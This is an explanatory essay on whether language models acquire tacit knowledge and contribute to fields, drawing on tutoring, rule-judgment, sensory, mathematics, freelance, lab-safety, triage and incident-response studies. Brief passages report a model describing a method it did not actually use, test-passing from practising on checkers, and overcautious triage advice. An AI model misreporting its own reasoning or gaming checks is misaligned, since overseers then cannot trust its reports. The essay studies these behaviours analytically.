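They used 700 tutoring conversations with first to fifth graders that Wang and colleagues had collected. Each ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and Wang's group had asked expert teachers what they would have said instead. In one conversation, a child answered that Mike had ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert also praised it, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

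Wang's group had also interviewed four expert tutors, using techniques related to the critical decision method. They used the interviews to develop a guide with three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced eight steps for the tutor, which were to identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, invite another attempt, check understanding and finish with encouragement. GPT-4o's training data ended before Wang's group published their guide, so the model is unlikely to have copied the guide.

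The researchers then tested the guidance with both a model and people. GPT-4o used it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. Separately, 456 adults with no experience of maths tutoring each replied to five mistakes. Most of these adults had first read one of the guides. GPT-4o scored all the replies out of ten. The scores are averages of ratings for usefulness and caring, and the model's replies were also rated on how human they sounded, which counts towards their average.

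| Guidance | Model's replies: points gained over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| The experts' own account, from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's account, written without seeing conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's account from 320 conversations, limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's account from 320 conversations, in any form | 0.716 | −0.088 |

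Scores were higher with the guidance in the last row than with the experts' own account, by 0.246 points for the model and 0.517 points for the novices. The novices who used this guidance scored about the same as the experts, though the estimate is too uncertain to show that they were equal. The conversations mattered, because without them GPT-4o's guidance did no better than the interviews.

The improvement was clearest in tone. Novices with GPT-4o's guidance came 0.818 points closer to the experts on caring than those with the experts' account, but the difference in usefulness could be due to chance. In the model's own replies, caring rose by 0.448 points, but the 0.170-point rise in usefulness could also be due to chance. Two of GPT-4o's eight steps include encouragement, and about 60 per cent of the replies that followed them opened with something like "Great job". The experts' guide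 lists encouragement as one of many options.

Cho and colleagues go too far in taking the result as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, because an expert could easily have said "praise the child first". The interviews produced a scheme for classifying decisions, not the experts' best advice to a beginner. The researchers could have made the comparison fairer by asking the experts to write eight steps of their own.

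GPT-4o seemed to learn something about maths tutoring as well as politeness. When the researchers replaced its guidance with general teaching tips from two universities' websites, its overall scores stayed about the same, but its usefulness scores fell by 0.404 and 0.603 points. Guidance from one to three conversations produced replies of uneven quality, at or below the experts' level, while guidance from many conversations reliably produced better replies than the experts'.

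That last result depends heavily on the scoring. GPT-4o wrote the guidance, used it in the first test and marked the replies. Eight experienced tutors checked its marking on 40 replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which probably matters more for learning. Scoring with another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, and repeating the first test with two Claude 4.5 models both led to similar conclusions. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, guidance from the conversations worked no better than no guidance. The study didn't measure whether any child learned more.

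A payment company could try the same thing with its incidents, but its data would probably be worse. The tutoring data pair a novice's reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake. Incident records usually show only what one team did, so the company would have to ask experienced engineers what they would have done in a newcomer's place.

A model can also ask people what they know. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that starts with only the name and column headings of a company's data table. It questions employees, criticises its own draft description, and follows up when someone mentions a colleague who may know more. It recovered all the information about the table in 94.9 per cent of 864 trials, and could do so without reaching the one specialist. However, language models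 played the employees, and an employee could state each fact. Real staff may hold things back or, like the early laser builders, not know which details matter.

### The letter and the spirit of a rule

Safety work also requires people to notice when following a rule would defeat its purpose. The payment company's ten-minute rule, for example, is meant to ensure that payments are working again. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether models respond to a rule's purpose as well as its wording.

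One of their rules bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the rule without dirtying the floor, while someone with very dirty bare feet follows the rule but defeats its purpose. The engineer's problem is like the second case, because closing the incident would obey the runbook but might leave customers unable to pay.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models judged whether characters in such stories had broken a rule. Some of the stories were already online, and the researchers wrote matching ones after the models' training data ended. The rule's wording and its purpose both influenced the judgments of people and all four models in both sets of stories. People gave slightly less weight to wording in the new stories, and so did every model. The researchers hadn't expected this shift, and the models couldn't have read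 about it, so memorised answers are a poor explanation for it.

The models' average judgments still correlated closely with people's when the researchers tested four newer models, reworded the instructions and reversed the answer scale. The median correlation was about 0.91 and the lowest was 0.775.

In another test, the researchers told models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds first. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to hurry. The instruction didn't affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, which was reasonable because it didn't change how much computation they could do. It did affect the answers of Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3, but only partly in the way it affects people's.

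These results are good evidence that models have learned an unwritten sense of how rules work, since there is no formula for weighing a rule's wording against its purpose. But the new stories closely resembled the old ones, using the same four rules with details changed, such as a parrot in place of a monkey in the restaurant that bans dogs. The models' answers also generally varied less than people's, so asking one model many times doesn't show how much a group of people would disagree. And judging that a stranger has broken the spirit of a rule is easier than keeping an incident open when the runbook says it can be closed.

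### Colour, touch and movement

Models can learn some things about the senses from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues showed that text-only models represent colours in a way that partly matches a standard map of human colour perception, where similar-looking colours lie close together. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

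In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) also looked at touch, smell and movement. They had four models rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with ratings from more than 4,000 people. Some questions were general, such as how exciting a word is, and others were about the senses and movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

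The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. On the general questions, this was so in 16 of 28 comparisons. It was so in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study, gave correlations for single features:

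| What the question asked about a word | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight, which suggests that training on images helped. But the two models also differed in other ways, and the same pattern was much weaker in two Google models. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that models trained on images did no better than matching text-only models at telling sensory contrasts apart, with accuracy ranging from 50 to 70 per cent.

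Examples can fill some of the gaps. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for sight had almost no relation to people's. They trained it further on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words, and it learned to predict much of what people report about their senses. On new words, the correlation between its ratings and people's exceeded 0.8 for seven of 11 senses and body parts, though taste reached only 0.56. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved its English ratings, even for movement, which the Dutch data didn't cover. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so what the model learned depended on how the researchers posed the task.

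Models can also have such knowledge without using it unprompted. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models relied too much on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.38, while separate groups of people would agree at above 0.9. When models rated words directly for qualities such as emotion or sound, the best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Larger models were better at rating but not at listing what came to mind.

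The carwash question exposed a similar weakness. In an outage, a model has to use the relevant fact before anyone asks about it. A model that can correctly explain, when asked, how long a backlog takes to clear may still close the incident too early.

### When a model misdescribes its own method

Models can also give a wrong account of how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used internally to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

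This probably happened because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of the method taught in school, but none of what happens inside the network. Unlike Polanyi, who could not explain how he cycled, the model gave a clear and plausible explanation that was wrong, which is worse for anyone checking its judgment.

Chlapanis and colleagues searched two small Gemma 3 models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of word. For some qualities, the best feature tracked people's ratings more closely than the model's own stated ratings did. In that sense, the models contained information that their answers didn't reflect. The result is tentative, because both models come from one family, and choosing the best of many features makes a close match by chance more likely.

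The critical decision method's caution about asking experts "why" therefore applies to models too. Researchers have an advantage with models because they can measure and change what happens inside them, but so far they can explain only small parts of models' behaviour.

### Which kind of tacit knowledge

Most of these studies use the phrase "tacit knowledge" loosely or not at all. In Collins's terms, they bear on different things.

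| Finding | Kind of tacit knowledge it bears on |
|---|---|
| Budding's argument about edited facts | None of the three directly, because it concerns how a model stores knowledge and not whether anyone can state it |
| GPT-4o's guidance for tutors | Mainly relational, because the guidance consists of advice that an expert could have written down |
| The agent that questions employees | Relational, and only what employees know they know |
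| Ratings of colour, touch and movement | What people can say about somatic experience, but not somatic skill |
| Claude's addition | Something like somatic, because researchers can describe a method that the model itself can't report |
| Judgments about the spirit of a rule | Collective, for rules that are familiar to the general public |

The evidence is strongest for relational knowledge, which models could always have learned in principle. The results on colour and touch matter less for an engineer at a screen than for a firefighter, who has to feel whether a roof is spongy. A model could rate the word "roof" perfectly and still be unable to feel whether a roof is spongy.

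The findings on rules matter most for safety judgment, but they concern knowledge shared by a very large group. People have written a great deal about when an exception to a rule is fair, and a model can learn from that writing. The staff of one company also share knowledge, such as how long the company will let an incident stay open because of a hunch, but perhaps only thirty people know this, and they may have written very little of it down.

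## Do models contribute to a field or only talk well about it?

Results from 2026 in mathematics and theoretical computer science have refuted Collins and Thorne's claim that language models had reached PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought. Many people hold the broader view that models can talk like experts but lack contributory expertise. The evidence on this from paid freelance work and from the laboratory bench is more mixed.

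### A disproof in geometry

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found more pairs in the grid by using longer distances. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65, counting each order and direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1 and gives about eight pairs per point.

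Erdős chose the best such number for each size of grid and got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, and most specialists believed him.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

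Sawin is one of nine mathematicians who explained and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes how Erdős's grid points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system of numbers that extends the ordinary fractions. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick a different number field, keep it fixed and let the points spread further out. Sawin worked through this approach and got the same bound as Erdős, with no sign that the choice of field mattered, so anyone who had tried it would have had little reason to continue.

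The model instead kept the size of the points and a small set of ordinary primes fixed, and used a sequence of increasingly complicated fields. In suitable fields, the chosen primes split into more and more factors, which come in mirror-image pairs. With s pairs, there are 2^s ways to take one factor from each. These choices fall into h classes, where h depends on the field, so some class contains at least 2^s/h of them. Comparing the choices within that class gives at least 2^s/h different numbers of length 1. Each is a step between two points one unit apart.

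The construction works only if 2^s grows much faster than h and the field's whole numbers don't become too thinly spread. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build infinite towers of fields that meet these conditions.

### What the model supplied

According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, one researcher used the model and two others verified the result. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the writing. OpenAI had included the question in a collection of Erdős problems it was using as a test, and had not built the model specifically for mathematics.

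Arul Shankar, another of the nine, read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In most of it, the model looked for a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the one that succeeded.

The model recognised that existing tools applied to this problem and found a way to set them up so that the calculation worked. Researchers had already used the same towers of fields to construct codes and pack spheres, and the step that sorts choices into classes resembles an older argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. In *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

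Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, explains why mathematicians had missed the disproof. Finding it would have required a mathematician to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, and think that other number fields were worth exploring. She would also have needed to know enough about those fields to see that the remaining question already had an answer.

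Jacob Tsimerman came close to finding a counterexample. He had looked briefly for one using number fields and thought of letting them grow more complicated, but he considers this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. His wariness was a sensible use of research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and methods are worth pursuing, but in this case it was wrong. The model either lacked this sense of what to avoid or persisted long enough that it didn't matter.

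### An algorithm nobody can run

The second result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2^n choices to try. Some algorithms are faster than trying them all, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much faster, called the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

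Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis. o(n) means a quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, so for any constant c > 0, the algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. It also counts how many choices satisfy the conditions, which is harder than deciding whether any do.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and there is a version in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The paper cites research on tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, as well as work on 3-SAT, so this model also seems to have looked well outside the problem's usual literature.

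OpenAI's model found a similar result independently. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of its algorithm, whose exponent is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n falls to zero very slowly. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store.

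OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use, but it still contributes to the field. Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have lost their support, though Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

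In other cases, people have supplied more than the question. Anthropic describes a result on the Riemann zeta function from August 2026, which Claude reached only "after some encouraging prompts". It first responded to the finding with scepticism, possibly because it had learned from its training text that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire had to learn from a Russian colleague how long to persist, and in Claude's case people had to supply some of that persistence.

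### How much of a contribution

Timothy Gowers, who also wrote for the companion paper, first misheard the news about unit distances and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky.

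Gowers then suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose experts need a hint k bits long, and then time t, to reconstruct the proof. Without the hint they could try all 2^k possible hints, so a rough measure of difficulty is 2^k + t. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit long, though Gowers would count it as more because it would have surprised most experts. The next hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid and then to try fields of increasing degree. Gowers, who admits he is "speculating wildly", guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof about a related problem of Erdős's.

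Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who wrote the companion paper could have found the counterexample if someone had gathered them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to. She also warns that a published success doesn't show how often models have wrongly claimed a proof.

Later results have answered some of these doubts by showing that models can do much more than find counterexamples. Gowers bet that models would soon solve problems that are difficult to dismiss as easier than expected. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

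Wood's point about failures still holds. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. He doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP soon (the question of whether a large family of problems that includes 3-SAT has efficient algorithms), because he thinks a solution needs techniques that AI won't find on its own (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). But in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and admits he failed to imagine it finding proofs itself.

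Collins's definition of contributory expertise requires only that someone can do a field's work and add to it. Models now meet that definition in mathematics. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) and *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) both cite the companion paper, so other researchers have begun to take up the result.

Models don't yet do everything that mathematicians do. Daniel Litt observes that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through lists of problems. Wood points out that the model's unit distance paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier ideas. Mathematicians learn from their profession how to credit earlier work, and a proof checker can't test whether an author has learned this.

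### The reply that these fields are hypernormal

Collins and Thorne account for successes like these by describing some sciences as hypernormal, meaning that researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that a newcomer has absorbed them all by the end of a PhD. Progress then consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles, which takes time and resources but no creativity or persuasion. They see no reason why machines that can master games with fixed rules shouldn't contribute to such a science. They conclude that if computers do contribute knowledge to a field, that field must be close to hypernormal.

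Parts of this description suit mathematics well. Erdős's list contains puzzles that are already defined. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and once a computer has checked one, its author has little need to persuade anyone. Collins and Thorne also distinguish actions that keep their meaning when the same movements are repeated, such as a salute, from actions that have to change with the occasion, such as a greeting. They think machines can copy the first kind, which checking a proof line by line resembles.

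Finding the proof probably took more than time and resources, since specialists worked on the problem for 80 years without finding the counterexample. Mathematicians agreed about what would count as an answer to Erdős's question, but they were mostly wrong about what the answer was and where to look for it. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas", and Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. A great deal of admired human mathematics only combines known tools, and nobody calls it uncreative, so the same standard should apply if Collins and Thorne object that the model did only that.

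The larger problem is the word "must". If a machine's success is enough to show that a field is hypernormal, no success can count against the theory, and "hypernormal" just means that machines succeed in the field. To make a real prediction, Collins and Thorne would have to say in advance which fields are hypernormal. Their example of a hypernormal field is molecular biology. They could also adopt something like Gowers's measure and predict that models will never find proofs that require long hints.

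Mathematicians agree on how to check an answer even when they don't know how to find one. AI developers can use this agreement to train models.

### Practice with a checker

Much of a current model's skill probably comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. In one common version, the model attempts the same problem many times and the training software compares each score with the average. For example, if a checker accepts two of 16 attempts at a proof, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.125. Each success is 0.875 above the average and each failure is 0.125 below it. The software adjusts the weights in proportion to these differences, making the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

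If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The score doesn't include an explanation of why an attempt worked. Over many problems, the model can learn things that nobody wrote down, such as when to abandon an approach or recheck a calculation. It learns them from the results of its own attempts, as a person learns from practice. It also gets quick feedback in an environment with stable rules, which are roughly the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein would trust a person's intuition.

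"Text-trained" therefore no longer describes these models well, because they start with pretraining on text but then practise. Collins and Thorne's claim that models improve only when people write can't explain a proof that no human had written. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how it trained the model that solved the unit distance problem, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from practice.

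What a model learns from this kind of practice depends heavily on the checker. A model that practises on software tests becomes good at passing software tests, which may not be the same as writing good software. Even a perfect proof checker shows only that a proof is valid for the theorem somebody typed in. Szeider therefore had to read the formal statement in OpenAI's 3-SAT work himself to see whether it expressed the intended result. He found that it did, though with a slightly weaker bound than the main paper gives.

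### Paid freelance work

Most paid work has no equivalent of a proof checker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average.

An agent receives the client's brief and any files that came with it, and has to produce the finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The agent's score is the percentage of projects for which they say yes.

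In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Many failures were obvious to anyone who opened the files. Some files were damaged, some videos were far too short, and some buildings looked different from one view to the next. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence that models contribute outside mathematics. It also suggests that they can succeed where a computer can't mark the answer, because people judge these projects by the standards of a trade. An agent that produces an acceptable advertisement or floor plan has met the kind of standard that Collins's master baker applies to a loaf. But it might have done so by imitating many good examples, without being able to tell when its own work falls short.

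The index makes the work easier in one respect, because it leaves out projects that depend on talking with the client and the brief already sets out most of what the client wants. In ordinary freelance work, finding that out can be a large part of the job. A designer may learn only in the second meeting that the client dislikes green. The evaluators also stand in for the client, who might have been stricter or more lenient.

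More than half of the projects still fail. A client who can recognise bad work loses little by trying an agent first, but one who can't would be taking a considerable risk.

### At the laboratory bench

Laboratory biology is a harder test, because bench work needs manual skill as well as judgment. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) gave models 322 written questions about practical laboratory problems, chosen to require know-how that is hard to find by searching. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent.

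Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are good guides for beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet, then measured how many completed a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory.

In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that help from a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

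The two studies measure different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. In the written test, an expert has already noticed what matters about a failed experiment and put it into the question, but a novice at the bench has to notice it herself. If she doesn't know that a detail is important, she won't mention it, and the model can't take it into account. The builders of the TEA laser had a similar problem when they asked for help without knowing that the length of a wire mattered. The novice also has to carry out the model's advice herself, with unpractised hands.

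The trial is therefore better evidence about how effectively written advice transfers a skill than about what models know. It also doesn't show that models are useless in the lab, because only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the whole set, so even a fairly large benefit could have gone undetected. Nor did it test whether models help experienced scientists, who know what to look for and already have the manual skills.

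It shows even less about the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer than the ones the novices used. A newer model may ask a novice better questions, or spot a mistake in a photograph that she wouldn't have thought to describe. That would help her notice problems, but she would still have to do the physical work herself.

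## Can models make the judgments that incident response needs?

A model can help a novice at a laboratory bench only after she notices what is going wrong. An agent that responds to software failures reads the graphs and logs itself and may have permission to change the system, so it needs some of the judgment that the payment engineer used.

She made several judgments that night. She noticed that payments were failing, diagnosed a bad release and chose to roll it back. If the rollback hadn't worked, she might have had to decide whether to stop taking payments. When the errors disappeared, she had to decide whether the incident was over. Researchers have tested models mostly on diagnosis, less on noticing problems and choosing an action, and hardly at all on deciding whether to stop a service or declare an incident over.

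Doctors make similar judgments, often with equally poor information, and medical researchers have spent longer working out how to score them.

### Advice for 45 patients

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), Kopka and Feufel tested whether models give better advice when told to think as experienced people do. They used 45 real messages from a website where people ask doctors about their symptoms. One person had felt pain near the chest while lying down at night. It eased when they sat up and went away after a few minutes, and they asked whether they should still see someone. For each case, two physicians agreed on whether the person should go to an emergency department, see a doctor in the ordinary way, or wait and look after themselves.

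Ten OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, answered each case ten times with each of three prompts. The default prompt asked only for the answer. The second, based on Klein's recognition-primed decision model, told the LLM to check whether the case resembled a typical one, recall the usual decision, imagine carrying it out and change it if it wouldn't work. The third listed the activities of the data/frame model, such as questioning a frame and comparing it with an alternative.

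| Right advice, according to the physicians | Default prompt | Recognition-primed prompt | Data/frame prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (2 cases) | 100% | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| See a doctor (30 cases) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-care (13 cases) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| All 45 cases | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the self-care cases. With the default prompt, models recommended a doctor or a hospital in 87 per cent of their answers to cases that needed neither. Across all three prompts, 88 per cent of the models' mistakes were recommendations for more urgent care than the case needed.

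These scores are less impressive when compared with a simple rule. Telling all 45 people to see a doctor would have been right 30 times, or 66.7 per cent, which matches the models' average with the data/frame prompt. The best result, from o3 with the same prompt, was 76.2 per cent. But the simple rule would have missed both emergencies, which the models nearly always caught.

The prompts may mostly have made the models less cautious. With the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1 went from never advising self-care to advising it in 43.8 per cent of the cases that called for it, but its accuracy on people who needed a doctor fell from 90 to 83.3 per cent. The worry with a less cautious model is that it will send emergency patients to an ordinary appointment. GPT-4.1 did this in 4 of 20 answers with the data/frame prompt and never with the default prompt. Those four answers concerned only two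 patients, so the difference may mean nothing, and Kopka and Feufel warn against drawing any conclusion about safety.

It is also unclear how much the ideas from naturalistic decision making contributed. Both new prompts asked for a written analysis before the answer and the default prompt did not, so the models may have improved from writing more. Kopka and Feufel reply that models with built-in reasoning improved too. That is some evidence for their view, but a prompt that asked for an analysis of the same length, without the theory, would have been a better comparison.

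Neither prompt helped GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test. It almost never advised self-care, and its overall accuracy was between 52 and 58 per cent whatever the prompt. GPT-5.1 had improved with both prompts, so Kopka and Feufel suspect that the newer version had shifted towards recommending professional care. An incident team that has found the right level of caution for one version of a model would therefore have to recheck it after an upgrade.

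### Changing one's mind by the right amount

The patients' messages arrived complete, but incident responders get their information in pieces. Medical educators use the script concordance test to assess how people revise a judgment when they learn something new. The test-taker reads a short case and a hypothesis, learns one new fact, and rates how much more or less likely the hypothesis has become, on a scale from −2 to +2. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung might then learn that the patient has just taken a long flight.

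A panel of experienced clinicians takes the test first, because the questions have no single right answer. A candidate's credit for an answer is the number of panel members who gave it divided by the number who gave the most common answer. If nine clinicians chose +1 and six chose +2, an answer of +1 earns full credit and +2 earns 6/9, or about 0.67.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 750 such questions and compared their scores with those of medical students, residents and senior physicians. The best model, o3, scored 67.8 per cent. The models did about as well as students or better, but worse than senior residents and attending physicians. They chose the ends of the scale too often and rarely rated a new fact as making no difference.

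The payment engineer made the same kind of judgment when errors stopped after forty seconds. Falling errors would normally support her hypothesis that the rollback had fixed the problem, but she thought the speed of the fall counted slightly against it. A responder who treats every new reading as decisive will keep changing theories, or will settle on one too early.

Part of the models' shortfall may come from how they use the scale. Panels tend to prefer moderate answers, so a model that moved all its extreme answers one step towards zero would probably score higher without understanding medicine any better. The scoring also treats agreement with the panel as correct, but experts can share a mistake. The models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

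Diagnosis also requires thinking of the possible explanations. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for Science-Based Medicine, quotes a study that tested models up to Grok 4 on 29 clinical cases. They failed more than 80 per cent of the time when asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early signs, and less than 40 per cent of the time when asked for the final diagnosis. Failure rates that high for every model suggest strict marking, but the gap between the two tasks matters for incident response because responders have to act on early signs.

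Novella also points out that whoever writes up a case has already done much of the work by choosing which facts matter and leaving out most of the rest, often knowing how the case ended. He concludes from this and from the scores that models cannot really think. The study cannot show that, but his point about prepared cases holds either way.

### Spotting hazards in a laboratory

Noticing is hard to test with written questions because a question usually draws attention to what matters. LabSafety Bench, described in *Benchmarking large language models on safety risks in scientific laboratories* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), partly avoids this problem. It has 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 404 realistic scenarios in which a model must list the hazards or predict the consequences of an action, without options to choose from.

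The best models scored above 80 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, but none of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested reached 70 per cent on listing hazards. A multiple-choice question that offers "the solvent is near a flame" as an option already names the hazard. To list hazards, the model has to pick the flame out of a description that also mentions gloves, glassware and a fume hood.

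Noticing hazards is still easier in the scenarios than in a laboratory, because whoever wrote them chose to mention the flame. Every scenario also contains hazards, and the model is told to look for them. A person walking through a laboratory at the end of the day hasn't been told to look, and on most days there is nothing to find.

### Finding the cause of a software failure

Two public benchmarks show how researchers test models on software incidents. Jha and colleagues at IBM and several universities introduced ITBench in 2025. For its reliability tasks, they run a small but complete application, such as an online shop, and deliberately break something in it. An alert fires, and an agent investigates by running commands and querying logs, metrics (such as memory use or error rates) and traces (records of a request's path through the system). In some tasks, the agent must identify the faulty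 component and the chain of effects that led to the alert. In others, it must repair the fault, and the benchmark mainly checks whether the alerts have cleared.

OpenRCA, introduced by Xu, Zhang and colleagues in the same year, uses recordings instead of a running system. It contains 335 failures from three companies' systems, including a bank's, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. For each question, the agent is given a period, often half an hour, in which something failed. It must identify some combination of the component responsible, the reason and the time the failure began, to within a minute. The agent fails the question if any part of its answer is wrong.

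| Benchmark | Judgment it tests | Early result, 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench, reliability tasks | Diagnosis and repair | 13.8% resolved | – |
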